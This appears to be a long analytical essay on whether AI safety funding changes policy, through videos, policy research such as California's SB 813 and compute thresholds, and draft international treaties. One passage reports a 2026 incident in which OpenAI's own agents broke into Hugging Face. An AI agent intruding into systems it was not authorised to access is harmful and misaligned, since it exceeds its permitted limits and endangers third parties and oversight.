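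Miles's high audience weight comes from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a regular social evening, to name AI safety video makers. Everyone thought of Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. The poll is a sensible way to find out who recruits researchers. But a donor who wants a law may care more about reaching a retired teacher in a marginal constituency than a gifted computer science student, and that could completely change the ranking.

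For comparison, Abramovitch and Chen calculate that a dollar spent promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about eight minutes of viewing. The better channels get well above that. Mox has since cited about 120 minutes per dollar when promoting a paid fellowship for 20 new video makers. But that figure covers channels that survived. Some beginners will make videos that nobody watches, and the average should include their costs too.

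### From watching to writing

One forum commenter compared counting viewer minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out to prevent malaria, arguing that minutes matter only if viewers go on to do something. Abramovitch largely agreed, saying he really wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to government.

The formula also counts every minute equally, so 4 million people watching for an hour (240 million minutes) score higher than 100 million people watching for two minutes (200 million). A campaign that needs most voters to have heard of a problem might well prefer the larger audience, but one that needs a few thousand committed volunteers would not.

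The actions that a video prompts are rarely counted, but a count exists for one by Siliconversations, a YouTube channel that the Future of Life Institute has funded. The video, made with the campaign group ControlAI, was entirely about emailing elected representatives and led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. Rational Animations also worked with ControlAI on a video, which got far more views but led to fewer emails. The obvious explanation is that the Siliconversations video kept asking people to write, although the channel's regular viewers may also have been more willing to do so.

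Even 2,000 emails may have little effect. If they had been split equally among the 535 members of Congress, each office would have received about four. They might get noticed if they were sent to the members of one undecided committee, but an email is still several steps away from a governance outcome.

Experiments rarely measure actions like these because few people take them. If 2 percent of a control group wrote to a representative, compared with 3 percent of people who had watched a video, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Asking people to rate how worried they are on a scale of one to five is much cheaper.

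### *The Day After* and its most important viewer

The Future of Life Institute gave its annual award to the creators of *The Day After* and *WarGames*, two 1983 films about nuclear war. In a message to supporters, the institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) draws the lesson that powerful stories can bring about positive change, and applies it to AI.

About 100 million Americans watched ABC's broadcast of *The Day After*, a film in which a nuclear attack devastates Kansas, on November 20, 1983. Researchers surveyed people before and after the broadcast and found only small changes in attitudes. The surveys may understate the film's effect, because weeks of publicity could have influenced people before the first survey. Most Americans also already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. AI is less familiar, so a film about it might have more room to change minds. Even so, if a film with that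 audience barely moved opinion, donors should be wary of a forecast that relies on a documentary with a tenth as many viewers to do so.

Trippenbach and colleagues count the film as a success and explain that viewers in 1983 could picture nuclear destruction because of Hiroshima and the Second World War. That success is hard to reconcile with their argument that people shut out messages that remind them of death, since a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas should have triggered that defence just as a message about AI would.

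The larger claim, made by admirers of *The Day After*, is that the film helped lead President Reagan to sign a nuclear arms treaty. He watched it at Camp David on October 10, almost six weeks before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles.

The documents support them only in part. In the same diary entry, Reagan wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent, which is an argument for keeping missiles. New American missiles began to arrive in West Germany three days after the broadcast. Reagan had already said in an April 1982 radio address that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, so he didn't get that idea from the film. The treaty also needed a willing partner in Moscow, which Reagan lacked until Mikhail Gorbachev took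 power in 1985. The film may have strengthened a conviction Reagan already held, but it is hard to find anything in the treaty that only the film can explain.

The influence of *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, is much better documented. The journalist Fred Kaplan reports in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan saw the film in June 1983 and asked his most senior general whether this could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, after further study, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The president's question links this governance outcome to the film. *WarGames* was an ordinary Hollywood release and needed no donor.

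Abramovitch and Chen suggest that an audience of just the president might deserve a weight as high as a billion. At that weight, Reagan's viewing of *The Day After* would count ten times as much as everyone else's combined. The figure is a guess, but it illustrates the case for reaching a few decision-makers well, and a private screening for a dozen senators costs very little.

But presidents are selective about what they watch. Reagan saw two films that a studio and a national network were about to show to millions of people, which is probably a large part of why the films reached Camp David. Leaders are selective about podcasts too. Chen wanted to include the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in the ranking because heads of state follow his show, while Abramovitch left him out because few of his episodes are about AI safety. Patel can also charge sponsors a great deal because of who listens, so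 the programmes best placed to reach powerful people may need donations least.

### Whether worried voters are enough

Most Americans already favour regulating AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites half a dozen polls that found a majority in favour, and a few repeated polls in which concern had grown. A film that only persuades more people to agree with regulation is therefore adding to an existing majority.

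AI risk lacks *salience*, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In polls, around 60 percent of people say they worry about losing control of AI, but legislators can safely ignore that worry if it doesn't affect how anyone votes.

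If a district has 300,000 voters, 70 percent of them want compulsory safety tests, and one in a hundred of those supporters would switch parties over the issue, then 2,100 votes depend on it. An incumbent could oppose the tests and keep the AI companies' goodwill if she expected to win by 60,000 votes, but not if she might lose by 1,000. Raising support from 70 to 80 percent would add only 300 votes to the 2,100, whereas doubling the share of supporters who would switch would add another 2,100.

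Public interest in AI regulation can rise quickly after events in the news. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, hardly anyone searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Neither the extinction statement that leading AI scientists signed in 2023 nor the international summit at Bletchley Park had produced a comparable rise. The inquiries into Meta's chatbots that month suggest that legislators responded to the same kind of story. Seismic's ranking predates the AI accidents and shelved releases of 2026, so AI may well matter more to voters now.

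Funders have noticed the gap between worry and action. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute helped set up, promises campaigns on messages "proven to move people from concern to action". Among these cases, the Siliconversations emails are the closest to such proof, but they come from a single video with no comparison group.

### Could alarm do harm?

Some people fear that frightening messages will backfire by making people give up. The Harvard audience offers mild evidence against this, since almost everyone who answered after the talk wanted the risk to be a global priority. People who had given up would have less reason to say so. But agreeing with a statement takes no effort, and despair could set in later. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which reminders of death made people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. That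 research wasn't about AI, and their own ranking doesn't show whether people found a message upsetting or dull.

Polarisation is another worry, because if voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause, the other party may block it. The Seismic test showed little sign of this, as messages about existential risk did badly with nearly every group. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while supporters of both parties shared a concern for children. However, people often follow politicians' lead, so opinion could still split after the parties take clear and opposing positions. Donors can reduce the risk of polarisation by funding messengers whom both sides trust and avoiding videos that vilify one party.

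Donors disagree about this. Besides its rule against inflaming public debate, the Survival and Flourishing Fund now consults a panel of nine outside organisations about grants whose good and bad effects are in dispute. Manifund says the fund's operator asked the panel to review 30 to 35 proposals in 2026. The panel can't veto grants, but it can warn a funder that a film might do damage before the funder pays for it.

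One objection is that warnings about AI risk advertise the product. Software that might end the world must be very powerful, and investors may pay more attention to the power than to the danger. Hoes and Gilardi's main result is consistent with this, because their extinction headlines raised people's belief in AI's capabilities. That result does not establish that those readers also became keener to use AI or invest in it. A video about a specific failure, such as a chatbot that gave a child dangerous advice, carries less of this risk, because it is hard to mistake for praise.

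## Policy research: experiments on officials and ideas traced into law

A legislator who worries about AI still has to decide what a law should require. Donors pay researchers to work that out and hope officials will act on the results. Two large studies have tested whether officials use research, but both involved policies more routine than AI.

### What officials do with evidence

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with a Brazilian association of municipalities. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores. They could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for the result of a real study. On average they offered tickets worth about $36, and they offered more for larger studies. Officials who saw a result generally moved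 their guesses towards it, though about a quarter didn't change theirs.

The second experiment involved 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials in which such letters had worked. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 percent of the uninvited mayors' municipalities were using reminder letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points.

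Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors (about 334) came, so the session led roughly 33 more municipalities to send the letters. Averaged over everyone invited, the effect is just under four percentage points. A think tank that sends a report to 881 offices should probably expect a smaller effect, because these mayors heard about the research from an organisation they trusted, and the policy was cheap and easy. The experiment also can't show how much the evidence mattered, since the mayors might have responded just as well to a plain recommendation.

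*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. Each trial tested a change to a letter or email, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. The cities adopted only 27 percent of the changes, even though city staff had helped design them, the legal and political obstacles had already been cleared, and the evidence came from the cities' own residents.

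The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30 percent of the changes that had clearly worked and 25 percent of those that had apparently made things worse. Forgetfulness doesn't explain this, because in 14 of 15 cases the staff who recalled a trial's results had them right. The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending the letter before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases where they had, and in 6 of 52 where the letter was new. When the researchers asked what would help, city employees chose priority from decision-makers over money or training, and ranked stronger evidence near the bottom.

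So officials can learn something, remember it and still not use it. An AI law that needs a new inspectorate resembles the new letters, but unlike a notice about traffic fines, it has opponents. Adding a clause to a bill already before the legislature is more like rewording an existing letter. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a donor who pays for a report should also pay somebody to keep pressing officials after publication.

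### Why American donors pay for research

Pressing officials to pass a particular bill is lobbying, which American tax law treats very differently from research. Most think tanks are public charities, which may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of their work. A charity can instead choose to limit its lobbying spending to 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable work and smaller shares of the rest, up to $1 million a year.

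Private foundations face a stricter rule. A foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a 20 percent tax on the amount, and must try to undo the spending or face a much larger tax. It can still support a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. If a think tank plans a $400,000 project on AI audits and budgets $100,000 of it for lobbying, a foundation can safely give up to $300,000.

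The law makes an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study or research, which may still reach a firm conclusion and even endorse a bill. The researchers must set out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion, make the work available to more than one side, and avoid directly urging readers to contact their legislators. A foundation can therefore pay for a report that concludes a bill should pass, but not for a postcard telling voters to call their senator about it.

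Despite the limits, rich people can still pay for lobbying by giving to a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely but can't offer its donors a tax deduction. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises AI safety campaigners for using such a group in a way that obscures where their money comes from. Donors' preference for research may therefore reflect tax law more than a belief that research works better.

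### Independent verification, from paper to statute

In 2019 Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed *regulatory markets* for AI. A government would set a goal, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to meet it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would monitor the results and take away the licence of any regulator that missed the goal. The idea had links to the industry from the start, because Clark worked at OpenAI and Hadfield was an adviser there. Clark later co-founded Anthropic.

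A nonprofit called Fathom turned a version of the proposal into a California bill, SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney wrote in 2025. Fathom was the bill's sponsor, which in California means an outside group that proposes a bill and argues for it. Hadfield is Fathom's senior adviser. Fathom says in *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* that it is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from corporations, including AI companies. This doesn't rule out donations from people who own shares in those companies.

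The first version of the bill would have let California's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A company whose model had a certificate could defeat almost any lawsuit over injury or property damage, unless it had caused the harm intentionally. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) strongly criticises this idea. If a company put self-driving software on the road despite knowing of serious faults, and a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Certifiers competing for customers would also have a reason to lower their standards. Although Fathom refused corporate money, it had an interest in the bill, because it hoped to become one of the certifiers and believed that only a handful of organisations would qualify.

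The bill then lost its most controversial parts, one after another:

| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the verifiers | Must AI companies hire one? | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | No | A certificate defeats most claims |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general | No | The court presumes the developer took care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
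| July 2026 amendments | State agency, using a new commission's criteria | No | An audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case |
| Signed September 9, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No | An audit can help a company's defence |

According to EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, McNerney partnered in June 2026 with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose own bill, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws, but AI companies don't have to buy them, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. Neither law includes Clark and Hadfield's central requirement that companies hire a regulator.

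The idea survives in the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. A federal centre would license *independent verification organisations*, the term SB 813 also uses, and developers of the most advanced models would have to hire one twice a year. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praises this section because the verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, as well as whether it follows its own rules. The draft did not force companies to obey the verifiers, though an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. Transformer expected the proposal to stall, since House Democrats had signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were sceptical.

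Fathom had planned for the idea to spread. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman said in *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules* that other states could copy McNerney's bill and create a policy "that can be national, even if it’s not federal". In April 2026 Virginia ordered a study of independent verification organisations, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut then approved a pilot programme. A bill in Ohio also uses the term. Fathom is probably the source, because the same unusual phrase appeared in several legislatures after Fathom promoted it. Testimony from the people who wrote the federal draft would be better evidence of its origin.

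### Why SB 813 passed

Fathom clearly had a part in the bill, since its sponsorship is on the public record. It is harder to say whether California would have passed something similar without Fathom.

One rival explanation is that AI companies wanted the law. Anthropic called for outside testing of AI systems in March 2024, a year before the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wanted the tests to be compulsory. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported a stricter Illinois bill, which makes large developers pay for yearly audits. But neither company was among SB 813's registered supporters on July 1, when the state Senate had already passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7.

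The industry does not seem to have been the main force behind SB 813. Companies stood to gain from the bill's protection from lawsuits, but legislators cut it back at the first hearing. TechNet, a trade association, opposed the bill throughout, and the California Chamber of Commerce was still asking for changes in July. The industry did help the bill, perhaps unintentionally. In a letter against AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and others had complained that AI auditing lacked standards and qualified auditors. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes the letter as a sign that the state needed a framework for auditors, which SB 813 offered.

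Legislators' own interests explain more. Over the previous two years they had written compulsory audits into bills on frontier models, health care and chatbots for children. They took the audits out of three of those bills, and Newsom vetoed a fourth. Plenty of people in Sacramento therefore wanted audits without prompting from Fathom. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported in 2025 that SB 813's softer approach had won over some opponents of an earlier, tougher bill. In his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney credits a panel of experts that Newsom had appointed. The panel's final report came out in June 2025, two months after the bill's first hearing, so it can't have given Fathom the idea. But it gave Newsom a good reason to sign the bill, which followed his own experts' advice.

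The third rival explanation is the series of AI security incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report", published in August 2026, describes the most serious one, a July attack in which the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. By then the bill was more than a year old. The incident can't explain the proposal or the Senate vote, though it may have helped the bill in the Assembly and with the governor. McNerney's statement on the signing mentions that week's warnings about AI agents.

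The incidents probably did more to speed up the law than to get it passed. On September 18, nine days after signing it, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of its deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside AI companies and developing an AI "kill switch". He might well have signed a voluntary bill without the incidents, but it is hard to see why he would have accelerated it so soon.

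California would quite possibly have a register of auditors even without Fathom, since that was Bauer-Kahan's project. The voluntary upper tier of state-approved verifiers is the part most likely to have depended on Fathom. That tier counts as a governance outcome because it changed the law, but it will achieve little unless companies hire the verifiers and the verifiers can afford to be independent. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided free. A verifier that needs such gifts from the company it is examining may struggle to stay independent.

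### The training-compute threshold

A *compute threshold* limits a law to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, usually 10²⁶. A data centre performing 10²⁰ operations a second would take about 12 days to reach that number. Researchers liked this measure because a company can estimate it before training the model, and because a high threshold exempts small developers.

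In July 2023 a group led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy had funded, published "Frontier AI Regulation". Hadfield and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were co-authors. The paper gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a possible threshold for regulation. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

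The matching number suggests that officials drew on Anderljung's paper, but it doesn't prove it. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An official who wanted a round number just above the best existing model would have picked 10²⁶ without reading the paper. Epoch also had Open Philanthropy money, so that official might still have relied on funded work. But 10²⁶ wasn't the inevitable choice, since the European Union settled on 10²⁵ for a similar purpose.

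Better evidence came from Politico, which reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, had played a key role in drafting the order, including its reporting requirements. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. But the White House might have included the requirements without RAND's involvement, because officials who ask for help with a draft usually have some idea of what they want.

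President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By then the threshold had also appeared in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safeguards and set up a state body to oversee them. One of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had supported. The legislature passed the bill despite bitter opposition from much of the industry, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

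In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating models by their size and cost instead of the risks they pose, and warned that small models could be dangerous too. A year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold was probably not why he vetoed the earlier bill. SB 53 requires much less of companies, mainly that they publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Wiener had removed a requirement for outside audits from the bill. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

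Donors should count SB 1047 as a loss and SB 53 as a separate, smaller success. SB 1047's sponsors could plausibly argue that it helped lead to SB 53, since Newsom announced his panel of experts when he vetoed the earlier bill, but almost any failure can be redescribed in this way. Some other proposals had less effect. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the letter at length in its analysis and notes that "clearly no such pause has occurred."

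A computing threshold can also stay in law after the reason for it has weakened. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 could then be matched in 2026 with an eighth of that, and a law with a 10²⁶ threshold would not cover the newer model. Legislators have started to combine the computing threshold with a revenue threshold. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Illinois bill uses the same figure.

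### Ready proposals and policy windows

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, is the best-known account of how policy ideas can go unused for years before they are adopted. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy, and concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists work on proposals for years, often before anyone in power is interested. Occasionally a crisis or an election opens a *policy window*, and someone who has been waiting for the chance presents a finished proposal as the solution to a current problem. The window soon closes, so there is rarely time to develop a new proposal.

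On this account, policy researchers need to have a workable text ready when demand for a law arrives, but they don't need to create that demand. The donor pays for the years when nobody wants the text. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the organisation spent two years developing its model. When Newsom wanted to respond to the events of the summer, he had a new law to accelerate. The American cities' experience also fits this account, since they had cheap, tested changes to their letters ready to use, and mostly didn't use them because nobody in charge had made it a priority.

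Kingdon's account is very hard to disprove. Most laws resemble some earlier paper, and if a proposal fails, its supporters can always say the policy window hasn't opened yet. The claim should be rejected if drafts or emails showed that officials had settled on a provision before they saw the research. It would also be in doubt if states without a ready proposal passed equally good laws equally fast after the same crisis. Newsom's order is weak evidence against it, because parts of the order go beyond anything in SB 813.

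Researchers could also compare how often funded and unfunded proposals become law. Suppose they list 200 current proposals for AI laws, 50 of them paid for by donors, and legislatures enact 12 of the 200 after the next serious accident. If three of the 12 were donor-funded, both groups would have a 6 percent success rate. If nine were, the rates would be 18 percent for funded proposals and 2 percent for the rest. That difference wouldn't prove the money helped, because donors may pick proposals that would have succeeded anyway. But equal rates would be strong evidence against the funding's effectiveness, and publishing the list beforehand would make that result hard to dismiss.

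### Did funded research narrow the debate?

Some critics think this research had a harmful effect. They argue that donors who fear catastrophe have paid for so many experts on the most powerful models that legislators neglect discrimination, surveillance and bad decisions by ordinary software. This complaint was prominent in 2023, during the dispute over the Horizon fellows in Congress. The compute threshold illustrates the concern. The Swedish algorithm that wrongly singled out women and migrants for fraud checks was tiny compared with a frontier model, so a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered it.

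The usual reply is that legislatures can deal with more than one kind of harm, as California's has. The Assembly committee's analysis describes seven earlier or pending California bills that included audits at some stage. Only SB 53 is about catastrophic risks from frontier models, and the others are about automated decisions, health care and companion chatbots. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* adds that the state has passed laws on deepfakes, watermarking and children's safety online. SB 813 also grew broader. The March 2025 version required certifiers to have plans for dangers such as biological weapons and AI models that escape control, while the July 2026 version gave priority to AI systems that state law already covers.

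Donors with other concerns are also active. The Omidyar Network, a member of the Humanity AI coalition, wrote in support of SB 813. It was once the main funder of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some members of SB 813's planned commission, and McNerney agreed to let it appoint two. That concession may have had no effect, because his summary of the signed law doesn't mention a commission.

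California is a weak test of the criticism, however, because its legislature passes a great many bills. Congress passes very few, so a bill about frontier models can displace other legislation there. The Great American AI Act would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Transformer, a supporter of the bill whose main funder is Coefficient, concedes that this could block some state laws on child safety without an adequate federal replacement. If Congress accepted that trade-off, the critics would have a concrete example of efforts to prevent catastrophe weakening protections for children.

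## Treaty proposals: what the research contains and what governments have taken up

California can license auditors for AI companies that do business there, but it can't send them into a data centre in another country. A company that fears a foreign rival also has a reason to oppose any rule that doesn't apply to the rival. Some donors therefore pay researchers to draft international agreements.

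A treaty framework has to settle what activity it limits, the threshold at which the limit applies, what members must declare, who may inspect them, which body decides, what penalties violators face, how members treat countries that stay out, and how a member can leave. Until recently, hardly anyone had tried to write all this down for AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that few concrete drafts existed, and offers a text for a moratorium that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. By July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) could compare eight proposals, though half of them were mainly about verification and did not specify a threshold.

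### MIRI's draft, clause by clause

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues covers all eight matters, and it is one of the strictest. Article I forbids members to build artificial superintelligence or to do anything that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Article IV therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

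| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer reports code and data beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The proposed ceiling on training is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ceiling would have made training it illegal. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models above the ceiling that companies had trained by mid-2025.

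Secret training would defeat such a limit, so Article V requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. An undeclared cluster of that size, working at half its top speed, would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. It would reach the monitored threshold of 10²² operations in just over a week, but would need two years to reach the forbidden threshold of 10²⁴.

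Like the thresholds in domestic laws, this one weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. Sixteen chips can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. After three years of progress at that rate, the same 16 chips could do in a year what would take 1.35 × 10²⁵ operations today, well above the ceiling. Articles VIII and IX therefore restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips. Members would interview researchers and keep track of where they work, and American and Chinese auditors would work inside some organisations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, so monitoring them is at least imaginable. But according to the draft's own commentary, a handful of people with ordinary computers could probably work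 on a different kind of AI undetected.

Members would have 120 days to register their clusters, then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Article VI extends the tracking to chip factories, which is made easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI processors. Article VII puts inspectors, cameras and power meters in the declared facilities, and Article XIII lets the treaty's technical staff test models trained under the rules.

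Article X provides for *challenge inspections* of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and no more than 20 a year in any one country. But the treaty's Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft names as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it, though no member had requested one by 2025. Intelligence from each government's own spies and reports from whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum, are meant to make up for the veto.

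Article XI lets the Council call for sanctions and require a violator to accept more monitoring or give up hardware. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The member is supposed to try sanctions first, unless the matter is urgent. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards, apparently by the same consensus rule, so the United States or China could also block a finding against itself. The draft therefore makes it harder for the two powers to inspect each other than to attack each other, which seems backwards for a treaty between governments that don't trust each other.

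Countries that stay out of the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips, and members could attack their projects. International law generally doesn't let a treaty impose duties on a state that never agreed to it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, and a training run is very different from one.

Article XV lets a member leave on 12 months' notice, but the member must hand over or disable its large clusters during that time and can still be attacked if it later works on superintelligence. Article XIV lets the Council amend the treaty without asking the other members, so by joining, Britain or Japan would accept rules that the United States and China could rewrite. Scher and colleagues think other countries would join anyway once they understood the danger, and the Council could admit some of them, but persuading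 them to join will be difficult.

### A less restrictive design

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would regulate powerful models without banning them. The treaty would again use a computing threshold, but crossing it would trigger audits. Public AI safety institutes, which several governments already have, would set and revise the threshold and help test the models. Accredited private firms could check each developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to know who was renting their chips, and member countries would oversee the chip supply chain. A network of the institutes could pause a project if it judged the risk unacceptable.

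The looser treaty would sacrifice much less if the danger turns out to be small, because companies could keep improving their models. It also relies on auditors recognising a dangerous model in time. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably, so they would halt improvements well before models become dangerous, perhaps for decades. The case for the looser treaty therefore depends on trusting the tests, because its restrictions would come too late if auditors missed a dangerous model.

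Donor-funded experts who want a ban disagree about how much computation it should allow. Four of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* set a hard ceiling, at 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses.

Verification equipment is a bigger problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals depend on tools that governments can't yet rely on, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a chip has been training. MIRI's draft would start with human inspectors instead, because its researchers think good on-chip monitoring is two to five years away. If a crisis made governments want a treaty quickly, they could have a text within days but would wait years for the best instruments to check compliance. Donors who have already paid for several drafts should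 probably fund those instruments next.

### Who pays for the drafts

Economic theory predicts that governments will fund little neutral treaty research, but they do fund it once their leaders want a treaty. From the late 1950s, when the United States was negotiating over a nuclear test ban, the Pentagon's research agency spent heavily on seismology to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. No such negotiation is under way on AI training, and an official who commissioned a draft treaty might reveal what his country would settle for or alarm its AI companies. President Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to the Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

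A $10 million funding call from the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, closed on October 23, 2026. It sought work on countries such as Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are part of the chip supply chain and could act as neutral parties in verifying an agreement between the United States and China. One of the call's five themes is helping those two powers coordinate. If the money were split evenly, that theme would get about $2 million, and not all of that would go to treaty design.

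The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin has more money but a wider remit. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to it over three to seven years, or between €7 million and €17 million a year. Manifund lists international agreements and verification as one of six subjects the fund supports. An equal split would give that subject about €1 million to €3 million a year, but the fund backs people and doesn't set projects, so the actual amount will depend on who applies.

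The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections in which leading AI companies examine one another under independent supervision. Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million. Treaty drafters need practical trials to learn what inspectors need to see and which trade secrets they would pick up in the process. An inspection between two American companies could reveal this, although it is much easier than one between two governments.

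The people involved are a small group. Scher and colleagues thank Oscar Delaney, one of the two drafters of the middle-powers call, for comments on their draft. Such overlap is normal in a young field, and Delaney may well have been a tough critic. But a draft that would let governments bomb data centres needs comments from people who dislike the whole idea, and donors could pay some of them to comment.

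### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, adopted in May 2024, is the closest thing to a treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it that September, although signing alone doesn't bind a country to carry it out. Members must make sure AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban uses that aren't. They have some choice in how they apply this to private companies. The convention lets countries exclude national security, doesn't cover defence and sets no limit on how powerful a model may be. Members report to a conference that has no power to inspect or fine them.

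In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to summarise the evidence on AI, as well as an annual dialogue among governments. Neither can make rules, and both leave out military AI.

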